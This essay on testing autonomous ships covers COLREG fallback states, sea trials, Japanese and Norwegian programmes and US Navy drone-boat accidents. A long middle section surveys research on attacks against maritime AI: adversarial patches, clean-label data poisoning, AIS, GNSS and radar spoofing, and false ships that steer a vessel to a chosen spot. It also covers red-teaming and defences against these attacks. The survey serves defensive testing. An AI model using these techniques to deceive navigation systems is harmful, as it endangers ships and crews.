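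Stopping can also create a new danger. Suppose own ship takes ten minutes and one mile to stop, and another ship is following one mile behind at 12 knots. If the follower keeps its course and speed, it covers two miles in that time and hits own ship just as own ship comes to rest. The follower would have to keep clear under Rule 13, but its crew may not expect a ship to stop in open water.

Own ship also keeps its duties, because COLREG gives no special status to a ship that has stopped but could still manoeuvre. A ship counts as "not under command" only if exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring, and it must then show two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A test should check that an uncrewed ship shows these signals when it is entitled to them.

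RBAT's own example of cutting power to the thrusters illustrates the difficulty. It works even if the steering computer has failed, but Kvinnesland and colleagues note that whether it leaves the ship safe depends heavily on the operation and its phase. A ship may drift for an hour far from land without harm, but not in a harbour entrance. The fault that triggers a fallback state can also make that state impossible:

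| Fallback state | What it needs | Faults or conditions that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Holding position | Thrusters, power and a position source | Thruster failure, or GNSS loss without another position source |
| Drifting with thrusters idle | Free water around the ship | Nearby shore or dense traffic |
| Anchoring | Suitable depth and seabed, and a working anchor system | Deep water, or a power failure if the release needs power |

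For this reason, testers should test each fallback state with each fault that may trigger it. The MASS Code says that more than one independent fallback state should be available if the risk assessment calls for it, and that being in one should not create an intolerable risk. It also says that the ship should alert its crew or remote operators when it enters a fallback state or cannot reach one.

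A lost shore link is the clearest case where stopping may be wrong. Under the Code, a single failure should not reduce the connection's capacity, so a test should cut one channel first and then all of them. If the operator was only monitoring, the ship can still sense its surroundings and steer, and continuing to a quieter area may be safer than stopping in a traffic lane. If the operator was steering, the ship needs to enter a fallback state at once or have software that can take over. The tester should cut the link in open water, during an evasive turn and with another ship close behind, and keep measuring the distance to all traffic until an operator regains control.

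## Experiments with deliberate attacks

An attacker can time a failure to do the most harm, whereas a worn cable fails at a random moment. An attacker can also choose the size and direction of an error and disturb several sensors at once. Estimates of failure rates for random faults or encounters rely on the assumption that these come from some distribution, which no longer holds when somebody deliberately picks the worst case.

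### Why random faults are a poor guide

Suppose false data shift the target's reported position in the crossing example by *s* miles, at an angle φ to the line between the two ships. Only the sideways part of the shift affects the calculated closest approach:

d_CPA = *s* · |sin φ|

A program with a half-mile limit holds its course if this distance is at least half a mile. When the position is shifted by 0.51 miles, that happens for about 13% of directions. Faults that shifted the position in random directions would therefore make the ship miss its turn in roughly one encounter in eight, while an attacker who picks the direction makes it miss the turn every time.

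Random errors of this size are also very rare. If a sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, an error of half a mile is 46 standard deviations and will practically never occur, but an attacker can produce one at will by transmitting false data. An attacker who can disturb two sensors will also do so on the same voyage, whereas random faults in both are unlikely to coincide.

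A clean run of 1,000 random faults therefore puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for such faults, but not on an attacker's success rate. If a harmful input exists within the attacker's reach, the risk depends on how hard it is to find. A program can search for it, much as in falsification. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, by Yeke, Pant and colleagues, presents a tool that uses temporal logic and optimisation to find false data that disrupt collision avoidance among robots. Some of these attacks stay within the normal range of sensor noise, so a check for implausible values would not catch them. The tool is for robots, but a shipbuilder's test team could use the same idea.

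### Entry points

| Entry point | False input | Possible effect | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | A printed pattern in view, or small changes to the digital image | The detector reports a vessel that does not exist, or misses or misidentifies a real one | Line of sight for a pattern, the data stream for image changes |
| Radar | Added or deleted echoes | A needless turn, or no turn when one is due | The ship's network, in the experiment described below |
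| AIS | Ships that do not exist, or false positions | The same as for radar | A radio transmitter in range, or the ship's network |
| GNSS | Counterfeit satellite signals | Own position is wrong, and so are all distances calculated from AIS | A signal stronger than the satellites' |
| Route data | A changed voyage plan, or false traffic that makes the planner change it | The ship goes where the attacker wants | The network of the ship or its remote operations centre |
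| Training data | Manipulated examples | The detector has a hidden weakness before delivery | The developer's supply of data |

Attacks on cameras and training data belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a trained model fail. A **patch** is a conspicuous pattern in one part of an image, while a **perturbation** changes many pixels, often too slightly for people to notice. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* describes research in which a model trained to recognise a submarine identified it as an unrelated object. The foundation considers AI with a single source of input, such as a camera, particularly vulnerable.

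Poisoned training data are harder to find because the attack is over before anyone tests the ship. *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) studies "clean-label" poisoning of detectors for objects such as buoys and kayaks. The attacker subtly alters the training images but leaves their labels correct, so anyone checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

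A test plan should record the access that each attack needs, because the safeguards differ by type of access. The cyber rules E26 and E27 make it harder to get into a ship's network, but they do little against false signals that arrive through the AIS or GNSS antenna.

### Attack tests at Plymouth

Researchers at the University of Plymouth have tested attacks on maritime AI using the university's own autonomous vessels. Walter, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, found that several kinds of attack worked on real vessels, with effects that varied in severity and differed from those in the laboratory. This difference is plausible because a pattern that fools a detector in a still, well-lit image may fail when the boat rolls or the light changes. Laboratory successes and failures are therefore both weak evidence of how an attack will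 perform at sea.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) then proposed a systematic way to find such weaknesses. Its method, RedAI, is a multi-part checklist for a red team, a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission. The team adapts the checklist to the system being tested and can use it both during design and after the vessel enters service. Tests on the AI of a real autonomous vessel revealed numerous vulnerabilities, ranging from poisoning to adversarial patches.

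A checklist lets two teams compare which attacks they tried. The number of weaknesses a team finds does not reliably measure the system's security, because a long list may mean a weak system or a skilled team. Before approving the system, the flag state would need to know which attacks failed and how much time and access the team had.

### A defence that compares three sensors

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, then tested a defence. They recorded camera, radar and AIS data with the uncrewed boat *Bauza* on several days between 2022 and 2024, in a test area near Plymouth. One neural network per sensor detects contacts and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust this number:

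- whether the other sensors report a matching contact
- whether the positions agree
- whether the ship's size according to AIS fits the size of its radar echo

The fusion includes a size check because tests with RedAI showed that a basic version could be fooled. A false AIS message might report a tanker where there is only a buoy. The radar and camera can detect something there, but the buoy's echo is too small for a tanker.

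Each check adds a fixed amount δ to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails. The result cannot go below 0 or above 1:

final confidence = initial confidence ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃

If each δ is 0.3, a false contact that starts at 0.75 and fails all three checks ends at 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, which the system raises to 0. A real contact that starts at 0.6 and passes all three ends at 1. But a small wooden boat that only the camera detects could also start at 0.6, fail all three and end at 0. The developer chooses the δ values, and larger values suppress more false contacts but also more real contacts like this boat.

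The team demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but the figures come from controlled tests on recorded scenes. For the spoofing tests, the researchers added false AIS and radar contacts to the data rather than transmitting them. The system displays its confidence to a remote operator and does not steer, so the tests did not measure collisions or compliance with COLREG.

### What "up to 100%" means

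Walter and colleagues measure success by **loss**, the average squared gap between the system's confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. For example, a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 has a squared gap of 0.49. A loss of zero means the system was right, with full certainty, in every example.

| Test | Loss without the defence | Loss with it | Reduction | Loss with another defence |
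|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | – |
| Combined perturbations of AIS and radar images | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patches in the camera image | 0.254 | 0 | 100% | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | – |
| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | – |

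The paper's summary gives reductions of up to 35% for combined perturbations and up to 100% for patches and spoofing. "Up to" matters most for spoofing, where the 100% reduction applies to a single false signal. With three false signals, the system's average confidence in the false contacts was still 0.69 with the defence, compared with 0.80 without it. Each spoofing result is based on 100 examples.

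A single false signal matches nothing from the other sensors, so it fails the checks almost by definition, as does a patch that appears only in the camera image. Several false signals may match one another, for example when a false AIS position happens to lie close to a false radar echo. This would explain why the defence worked much less well against three false signals than against one. Walter and colleagues argue instead that more false signals give the checks more information, which fits the improvement from three signals to five but not the drop from one to three.

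Ordinary JPEG compression did considerably better than the new system against perturbations, with a reduction of 61% over 100 scenarios. Walter and colleagues object that compression gave more variable results and can erase small, distant vessels. It also does not protect against false AIS signals. They suggest combining such defences with their own, which seems sensible.

In the 300 scenes without an attack, average loss fell, but the errors spread over a wider range. At least one real contact ended with a confidence below 0.23, which is under the threshold of 0.3 that the detectors had used for reporting contacts. For a look-out, dropping one real ship from the list of contacts can matter more than a lower average loss.

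The perturbations and patches also targeted the detection networks, not the checks behind them. An attacker who knows about the checks will try to pass them, so a fair test of any defence includes attacks designed against it. The differences between the systems are statistically significant, but that result applies only to examples produced in the same way as these, not to other kinds of attack.

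### The assumption that radar is hard to spoof

Walter and colleagues state that the Plymouth defence assumes a convincing false radar contact is very difficult to produce. An attacker who invents a tanker on AIS would also need a matching radar echo, and few people can put a tanker-sized object in the right place to produce one.

Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*, got around this difficulty by attacking the connection between the radar antenna and the display. They linked a ship simulator to a commercial radar display and assumed that malicious software was already on the ship's network. In 25 runs, the software added a nonexistent ship, and the display warned of a collision with it. In another 25, it altered the track of a slower ship that the victim was overtaking, so that the danger seemed to have passed. Both attacks succeeded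 in every run. The software also sent matching AIS messages, so comparing radar with AIS would have shown no discrepancy.

The experiment shows that treating radar as an independent check depends on the security of the ship's network, and test plans that rely on radar in this way should include that condition. It does not show that an attacker can fool a radar by radio from outside the ship. Navigation networks are usually offline, which makes access difficult but not impossible. Longo and colleagues cite a report that a consultancy got into a ship's navigation network from the internet in 2017 and deleted targets from the radar display. A camera might reveal the deception in good visibility, but probably not at six miles or in fog.

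The same study tested a detector that learns how the antenna normally transmits and flags data packets that deviate. It caught 99.2% to 100% of the false packets and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the genuine ones. Because radar produces so many packets, that error rate still led to between 9 and 39 false alarms a minute, depending on the test. A usable product would have to combine many flagged packets before alerting anyone. The detector also checks only how the packets are sent, so it would miss a false echo that came in through the antenna.

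### False ships that lead a real one astray

Software that follows COLREG is predictable, and an attacker can exploit this. Longo, Martelli and colleagues, in *Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors*, simulated an attacker who had access to the navigation network and had studied how the ship avoids others. The attacker inserted a false ship on a head-on course. The ship under attack turned to starboard, as Rule 14 requires, which took it towards a place the attacker had chosen.

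In 96,780 simulated runs, own ship came within 470 metres of that place on average, with a standard deviation of 371 metres. Longo, Martelli and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) collision avoidance*, extended the work to crossing and overtaking and reported a mean distance of 133 metres. Although the title refers to waypoint injection, the attacker does not have to write anything into the voyage plan. The false traffic makes the ship's own planner produce the new waypoints, so protecting the plan against unauthorised changes would not help.

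Own ship manoeuvred correctly for the traffic listed in its computer. Only a tester who knows the true traffic would notice that it left its route unnecessarily. The consequences depend on where the false ship makes it go. In the head-on simulations, the planner favoured short detours, which kept own ship within about 3,000 metres of its planned track. A developer can also restrict the planner to routes where the water is deep enough according to the chart. A false ship could then still delay the vessel, but could not make it run aground as long as the vessel's own position data were correct.

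The planner in the head-on simulations got its traffic data only from AIS. Longo and colleagues recommend adding cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), along with tools that detect hijacked data early.

### How common interference is

Laboratory attacks show what is possible but do not measure how often ships encounter interference. Two studies from 2026 estimate that frequency from AIS recordings. When a ship's receiver accepts a false GNSS signal, the ship broadcasts the false position, and anyone who collects AIS data can see the error. When jamming prevents the receiver from finding its position, the ship's reports may stop.

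*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) measured GPS spoofing worldwide. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) looked for spoofing and jamming around South Korea.

| | Raymaker and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | 1 November to 30 December 2024 |
| Data | More than 367,000 vessels | About 966 million messages from 37,460 vessels |
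| Sign of a false position | More than 5 km from the predicted position, faster than 60 knots, or on land | A jump that implies a speed of at least 58 knots |
| How they group ships | Lines between true and false positions intersect in the same area | Anomalies within 10 km and 30 minutes of each other |
| Result | 31 zones, 22 with strong evidence of spoofing | 48 events consistent with spoofing, 98 with jamming |

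Both methods look for anomalies that several ships share, because a faulty transponder affects one ship while a powerful transmitter affects many. In the world study, an episode counted only if at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were also implausible. Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 such episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of those observed. Some of these ships falsified their own positions, for example to evade sanctions.

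Of the 31 zones, 13 match outside reports of spoofing, including four in the Black Sea. Another nine, including one in the Gulf of Mexico, have a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the last nine are only suggestive of spoofing. The researchers graded the zones themselves, without blinding.

The number of affected ships depends heavily on how "affected" is defined. At its peak, the Gulf of Mexico zone contained 13 affected vessels by the strict definition and 1,196 if a single implausible report was enough. The strict definition leaves out shorter episodes and smaller errors, so Raymaker and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. The one-mile (1.85 km) error that causes a collision in the crossing example is well below their 5 km threshold. False positives seem to be less of a problem. In 22 busy ports without reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less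 than 0.1% of vessels and never more than 1%.

Many apparent attacks in the Korean data had harmless causes. Park and colleagues first removed about 3.4 million messages in which two ships used the same identifier or old data reappeared with a new time. In one example, a position reappeared 57 seconds late, after the ship had moved about 400 metres. Some of these delays may arise in the shore networks that collect the data, and those would not affect nearby ships. About a million position reports still looked suspicious. Of these, 86% came from 76 vessels with persistent sensor faults, and only 424 were part of the 48 spoofing events.

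Park and colleagues had no list of confirmed incidents to compare their events with, so they could not calculate how many were false or how many they missed. South Korea's military did announce GPS jamming in early November 2024, so some interference certainly occurred during the period. But AIS data cannot show the radio signal itself, and several ships may also lose contact because of a problem at a receiving station. The researchers therefore checked that messages from elsewhere kept arriving during the outages. In one case, no messages arrived from five ships southwest of Jeju Island for 16 minutes, while 356 others in the surrounding area continued to report.

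Both studies count only events that affected several vessels, so they do not measure attacks on one particular ship. They do show that a developer should treat false GNSS positions as a normal operating condition on some routes. About 15% of the episodes in the world study lasted more than two hours, so a ten-minute test with false positions would be too short for a ship that trades in the Black Sea. The median of 40 minutes is less useful for setting the length of a test, because the method discards episodes shorter than 30 minutes.

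### Four defences and what they leave open

Cross-checking sensors works as long as the attacker controls fewer sources than the software compares. Deciding what the ship should do when the sources disagree is harder. In the tests with late AIS data, the cautious rule was to act on the more dangerous position. This protects against an attacker who hides a real ship, but it lets anyone who can invent a ship influence own ship's route. If the software instead ignores contacts that only one sensor reports, false ships no longer affect the route, but the software may also miss a wooden boat without AIS. A test therefore needs both false ships and real ones that only one sensor detects.

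**Adversarial training** adds examples of attacks to a model's training data. Walter and colleagues added 197 patches to their camera model's training data, which reduced the loss from patches by 22% but made the model slightly less accurate on genuine objects. Such training is useful against known kinds of patches, but it does not protect against a false AIS message.

**Message authentication** uses a digital signature to prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures could have exposed the packets that Longo and colleagues inserted between antenna and display, provided the malicious software had no valid key. But they do not prove that a message is true. A ship whose receiver has accepted a counterfeit GNSS signal will broadcast a false position with a valid signature. Adoption will be slow because ships can stay in service for up to 40 years and replacing navigation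 systems is expensive. VDES, the possible successor to AIS that includes authentication, will be voluntary.

A detector of abnormal behaviour can trigger a fallback without recognising the particular attack, but an attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. If the ship responds by stopping, anyone able to disturb GNSS could halt it in a traffic lane, possibly for hours. Testers should therefore trigger the alarm repeatedly in dense traffic, when there is no real danger, and measure whether the ship's response creates one. Continuing on radar at reduced speed and alerting the operator would often be better than stopping.

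### What a pass can mean when the next attack is unknown

Attack tests cannot prove that a ship is secure, because a ship that withstands 100 known attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one.

A narrower claim can be tested. A threat model states what an attacker can reach, what they know, and how much they can change. The tester then does not need to predict the attack, only to cover everything that the model allows. Take this threat model for the crossing example, with invented figures:

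- The attacker can send any AIS messages, for any length of time.
- The attacker cannot affect the radar, the GNSS receiver or the ship's network.
- The radar gives every target's position to within 0.1 miles.

Suppose the planner always keeps 0.6 miles from every radar contact, and AIS messages can add contacts but never move or delete one that the radar reports. Then

true distance ≥ 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 miles

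whatever the AIS messages contain. The argument covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within the model. One gap remains, because enough false ships could leave the planner without any route that keeps 0.6 miles from everything. A search program can look for such cases by placing, say, up to ten false ships in the worst positions it can find. The pass then means that the search found no way to trap own ship with ten false contacts, which is limited but useful. As with any search, the tester should first check that the program can find faults planted on purpose.

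The threat model itself may be wrong. A developer who assumed in good faith that nobody could falsify radar would have had to revise that assumption once Longo and colleagues published their radar experiment. Walter and colleagues concede that no system is immune and aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. That goal is reasonable against criminals but less convincing against states, which may be behind some of the interference near conflict zones and may not mind the cost.

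Testing a ship only against false AIS messages does not show that it can sail safely through waters with regular GNSS spoofing. The flag state should therefore approve the threat model along with the test results and treat the model as an operating limit, like a maximum wind speed. If researchers publish an attack outside the model, or the ship gets a new connection to shore, the developer has to extend the model and repeat the tests.

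## Sea trials, ships in service and accidents

At sea, the software must handle radar echoes from waves, sun glare in the cameras and a hull that never moves exactly as the model predicts. A full-scale trial tests all of this together, but it can include only a few dozen encounters because each one needs real ships and crews. Ships in service meet far more traffic, but an officer on the bridge may prevent the mistakes that a flag state would want to count.

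### Staging a collision course

In a typical trial, own ship meets one or two cooperating vessels whose crews know the plan. The trial team works roughly like this:

1. It picks encounters that the software has already handled in a simulator, and fixes the starting position, course and speed of each vessel.
2. It agrees on a break-off point, at which the target turns away if own ship has not acted.
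3. The target settles on its course and the software takes control of own ship. Somebody stands by at the ordinary controls.
4. Recorders on every vessel log the true positions. Own ship also logs its sensor data, the software's commands and every moment at which a person took over, with the reason.
5. The team compares the tracks with those from the simulator.

MarineLink's *Marine Autonomy Put to the Test* describes a two-day trial of this kind, which MARIN directed on the North Sea with a navigation system from Robosys. Two months earlier, the software had passed 11 collision scenarios on MARIN's simulator. The plan was to repeat them at sea on a 26-metre crew supply vessel, with a research vessel and an anchor-handling tug as targets. This is a good use of scarce ship time, because any difference between the simulated and real tracks points to an error in the simulator or a problem with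 the sensors.

A person standing by to take over needs controls that work without the autonomous system. Maritime Robotics' *Field Demos of Autonomous Collision Avoidance* describes the *Telemetron*, a crewed boat that the Norwegian company converted for autonomous trials in the Trondheimsfjord and the Netherlands. The boat kept its original steering, so a safety driver could ride along and take the wheel.

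The break-off point limits what a trial can show. In the crossing encounter from earlier sections, both ships sail at 12 knots. If own ship has not turned five minutes before the collision, the target can turn 60 degrees to starboard and pass ahead at 0.7 miles. If the target waits until two minutes before, the margin is only 0.28 miles, or about 520 metres, and a real ship would use part of that to start turning. A sensible team therefore chooses the earlier point, so the trial doesn't show what the software would have done in the last five minutes.

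Some trials include targets that break the rules, a case that many proofs and searches leave out. Kufoalor, in *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance*, reports on North Sea trials that the Dutch research institute Deltares organised with the Dutch transport ministry, coastguard and navy. Some target vessels obeyed COLREG, and others made decisions that increased the risk of collision. The software found safe solutions in difficult situations, and "in most cases" it behaved much as an experienced mariner would expect. This is a judgement rather than a pass rate, and a flag state would be more interested in the exceptions.

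### Twenty encounters or three thousand

Small boats in sheltered water can complete many test encounters quickly. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), two vessels met ten times head-on and ten times on crossing courses, with no collisions or rule violations. One crossing took 15 seconds.

If those 20 encounters had been a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%. For each type of encounter, with ten runs, it would be 26%. Both vessels also ran the same planner, which in the head-on meeting correctly assumed that the other vessel would do half of the avoiding. That assumption may not hold for a fishing boat steered by a person.

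Tests with large ships take much longer. The crossing example lasts 15 minutes, and the ships may need another 15 to return to their starting positions, which allows 16 encounters in an eight-hour day. Two days without a failure would give an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 188 days with at least two ships and their crews. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) says its engineers rely on simulation early in design because ships, unlike cars, are difficult to test with full-scale prototypes.

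Kei, a vice president at the American Bureau of Shipping, argues in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that simulators should cover the rare and dangerous cases and physical trials should complement them. That seems right, because a single run at sea can expose a fault in the simulator, as the oscillating vessel in the Sim2Sea experiment did, but establishing that failures are rare would take more runs than anyone could afford.

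A trial is also the best way to find faults that nobody modelled, such as salt on a camera lens, a heading sensor mounted a few degrees off, or an alarm that the crew cannot hear over the engine.

### Taking over from ashore

A trial can test people as well as software. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a study in which five participants each played a captain responsible for ten ferries from a shore control centre. When an anomaly appeared on one vessel, they had to monitor it and take control if necessary. That vessel was a real research ferry in a sheltered Norwegian harbour basin. The researchers interviewed the participants about their situational awareness, workload and trust in the system.

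Five people are enough to find a confusing display, but too few to determine how long a takeover takes, since the slowest of five may be much faster than the slowest of a hundred. The five also knew they were being tested, unlike an operator in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift.

For this reason, some runs should include an operator who does not respond. In a 2023 white paper, the Japanese classification society ClassNK says the ship should then carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as going to the nearest predefined evacuation area and stopping there, or circling slowly with the rudder fixed until help arrives. Circling is easy to test in open water, but its safety in a traffic lane should be tested in a simulator first.

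### Japan's MEGURI2040 ships

The largest civilian programme is Japan's MEGURI2040, which the Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, started in 2020. In its first stage, six vessels carried out demonstrations from January to March 2022. ClassNK reports that seafarers supervised on board and that the systems avoided working fishing boats on commercial routes.

The best-known of these voyages was that of the container ship *Suzaku*. According to NYK (2022), a consortium of 30 companies sent it about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, with a shore centre that could steer it remotely. Riviera, a shipping news outlet, adds the figures that later accounts tend to repeat:

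- The voyage took 40 hours without an incident.
- The autonomous system was active for 99% of the time.
- The ship made 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg alone.

All of these figures come from the companies involved. If the outbound leg took half the time, the ship manoeuvred about every 11 minutes, which is impressive in such busy water. But the 99% figure doesn't show what happened in the remaining 1% of the voyage, which amounts to 24 minutes. That could have been one 24-minute takeover in a harbour, which would be unremarkable, or twelve two-minute takeovers, each in a close encounter, which would point to a serious weakness.

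The second stage has four ships, and all of them have passed an inspection by Japan's transport ministry. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists them:

| Ship | Type | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry | Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
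| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ro-ro ship for farm produce | Kushiro to Hitachi, about 1,600 km there and back | February or March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship of 749 gross tonnage | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

The shipping group “K” LINE says the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* passed on 9 February, after ClassNK had certified it on 27 January, but the foundation gives March.

The inspection is the strongest evidence here, because a government body carried it out. An advisory committee spent a year on safety standards and inspection methods and published its findings in June 2025. A ship must undergo tests of its sensors, route planner and other components that take over the crew's tasks. According to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Licenses Its First Autonomous Navigation Ro Pax Ferry*, the ferry went through two phases, becoming an "early-stage autonomous ship" in July and receiving its certificate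 on 5 December, after a demonstration of autonomous operation. ClassNK has since given the *Genbu* a class notation for autonomous navigation, which MarineLink (2026) describes as the first for a ship on medium- to long-distance coastal routes.

A pass means the ministry was satisfied with the tests. It is not a measured failure rate, and the announcements give neither the number of encounters nor a minimum passing distance.

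The Nippon Foundation borrows the term "Level 4" from the classification for cars, where it means driving without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The term describes what a system can do, not how much a ship uses it. *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (Nippon Foundation, 2025) announced the start of commercial navigation with autonomous functions, but the ferry's operator told The Maritime Executive that it would begin using the system as the crew became more familiar with it. The first months of "autonomous" service may therefore include many crossings on which an officer steered throughout.

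Crews also remained in charge during the *Hokuren Maru No. 2* trials, on a route with fog and many fishing boats. MarineLink's *K Line Conducts 1,000 Mile Autonomous Voyage Trial* reports three voyages from October 2023, during which the officers continued their normal navigation duties. K Line, assessing its own trial, concluded that the system perceived, analysed and decided "with a high degree of accuracy", but its statement includes no accuracy figure.

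On 30 January, the *Genbu* became the second of the four ships to enter commercial service, after the ferry (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). Two shore centres can support several ships at once, and the foundation announced a first simultaneous test in March. The transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships in preparation for full commercial operation around 2030. If it publishes data on interventions and encounters as well as successful voyages, this could become the first substantial public record of its kind.

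### What an intervention count measures

The number of times a person took over depends as much on the person as on how good the software is, so it does not measure the software alone.

Suppose the software turns five minutes before a collision would occur in every crossing. Over 100 crossings, the log would show 100 interventions if the master wants to see a turn ten minutes ahead, and none if the master is prepared to wait until four minutes before. With a half-mile limit, the same software would have passed every time.

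An intervention also prevents developers from seeing what would have happened next. They can partly recover this by loading the logged situation into a simulator and letting the software continue. Only the cases in which the ship then passes too close to the other ship count as failures. The weak point of every replay is that the simulated other ship has to behave plausibly, but the method at least helps distinguish interventions by a nervous master from those made necessary by dangerous software.

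The opposite error, in which the crew trusts the system too much, is harder to correct. The crew may fail to intervene in a close encounter that happens to end well, and the log will show a success. The developer should therefore also search the log for every encounter closer than the agreed distance, whether or not anyone intervened.

### Yara Birkeland

Norway's best-known autonomous ship is the electric container vessel *Yara Birkeland*, which the fertiliser company Yara developed with the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime. According to *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), the aim was to replace 40,000 truck journeys a year. The ship entered commercial service between Yara's factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik in 2022, with a crew on board. The company planned a two-year trial, after which the ship would sail by itself under supervision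 from shore.

The short route makes testing easier because the ship meets the same ferries and pleasure boats in the same water every week. The distribution of encounters is therefore known, and results from one month help predict those of the next. About 300 encounters without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate per encounter to 1% on that route.

But only encounters in which the software was in control count towards the 300. Voyages under an officer's command provide evidence about the batteries, the hull and the savings in truck journeys, but not about collision avoidance. So "in service since 2022" does not mean four years of autonomous navigation.

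### Avikus and the bridge left unmanned

Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, sells software that plans a route and speed, recognises other ships and can steer around them. Its most publicised voyage was in 2022, when the gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea. Avikus says the software controlled the ship for about half of the 20,000 kilometres and avoided other ships about 100 times, with the crew on board throughout. These figures don't show how close the ships came or how often an officer stepped in.

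In June 2026, Avikus, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the shipowner Polaris Shipping agreed to develop a concept for a bridge that could be left empty in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). The concept is for one of Polaris's very large ore carriers. The crew would stay on board and return to the bridge for the rest of the voyage.

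The agreement covers only a concept study. Polaris will supply data on how its ships operate, including how quickly people respond. Avikus will define what the navigation system must do, the shipyard will work out design changes, and ABS will review the concept and identify where it falls short of current regulations and standards. The four parties will then refine the concept to close those gaps. The study will produce a technical publication, not an approval, so the agreement is not yet evidence that such a bridge is safe.

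Response time will probably decide whether the idea works. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each cover 4 nautical miles between them in that time. The system therefore has to recognise a situation it cannot handle while the other vessel is still more than 4 miles away. A tanker is easy to detect at that range, but a wooden fishing boat without AIS may not be, so the system may call the officer too late.

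Avoiding collisions is easier in open ocean, but collecting evidence takes longer. At the rate recorded on the *Prism Courage*, about one avoidance every 100 kilometres, 3,000 encounters would take 300,000 kilometres under software control. One ship sailing continuously at 12 knots would need about a year and a half to cover that distance.

### The drone boat that woke up on a tow line

The most instructive failures have come from the US Navy, whose vessels are outside the MASS Code. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed craft out of a harbour in California when the craft accelerated and capsized the support boat. Other boats rescued the captain from the water.

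DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the first official explanation. A Navy spokesperson told the outlet that, according to a preliminary investigation, an "inadvertent command" had turned on the craft's engine. The spokesperson did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction was responsible.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock, allowing the craft to switch to autonomous mode. In that mode, the craft had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to another object.

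The craft sped off, swerved from side to side in front of the towing boat and pulled it over. The captain had no way to take control. The episode lasted about three minutes.

The cause was non-functional, since the system accepted a mistaken command when it should have refused it. A functional fault followed, because the avoidance rule made no exception for a vessel under tow. Each part of the software apparently did what its designers intended. A hazard analysis of what happens if autonomous mode starts too early could have found this combination. To test for it, engineers can connect the real controller to a simulator, place another boat 20 metres ahead, send the command and see whether the engine starts, which takes a few minutes.

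The lock was supposed to protect people from an unwanted start, but a remote message could remove it, so it offered little protection against mistaken remote messages. The Navy's remedy was a physical button on the boats and a more prominent display of the current mode. Unlike another software lock, the button cannot be operated remotely.

A few weeks later, two drone boats collided in another Navy test off California. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled and the other had struck its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Neither the companies nor the Navy would comment.

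The videos show that the collision happened, but its cause is less certain. One anonymous person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Manson's later account of the June accident puts much more of the blame on the operator. There seems to be no comparable public finding for the July collision.

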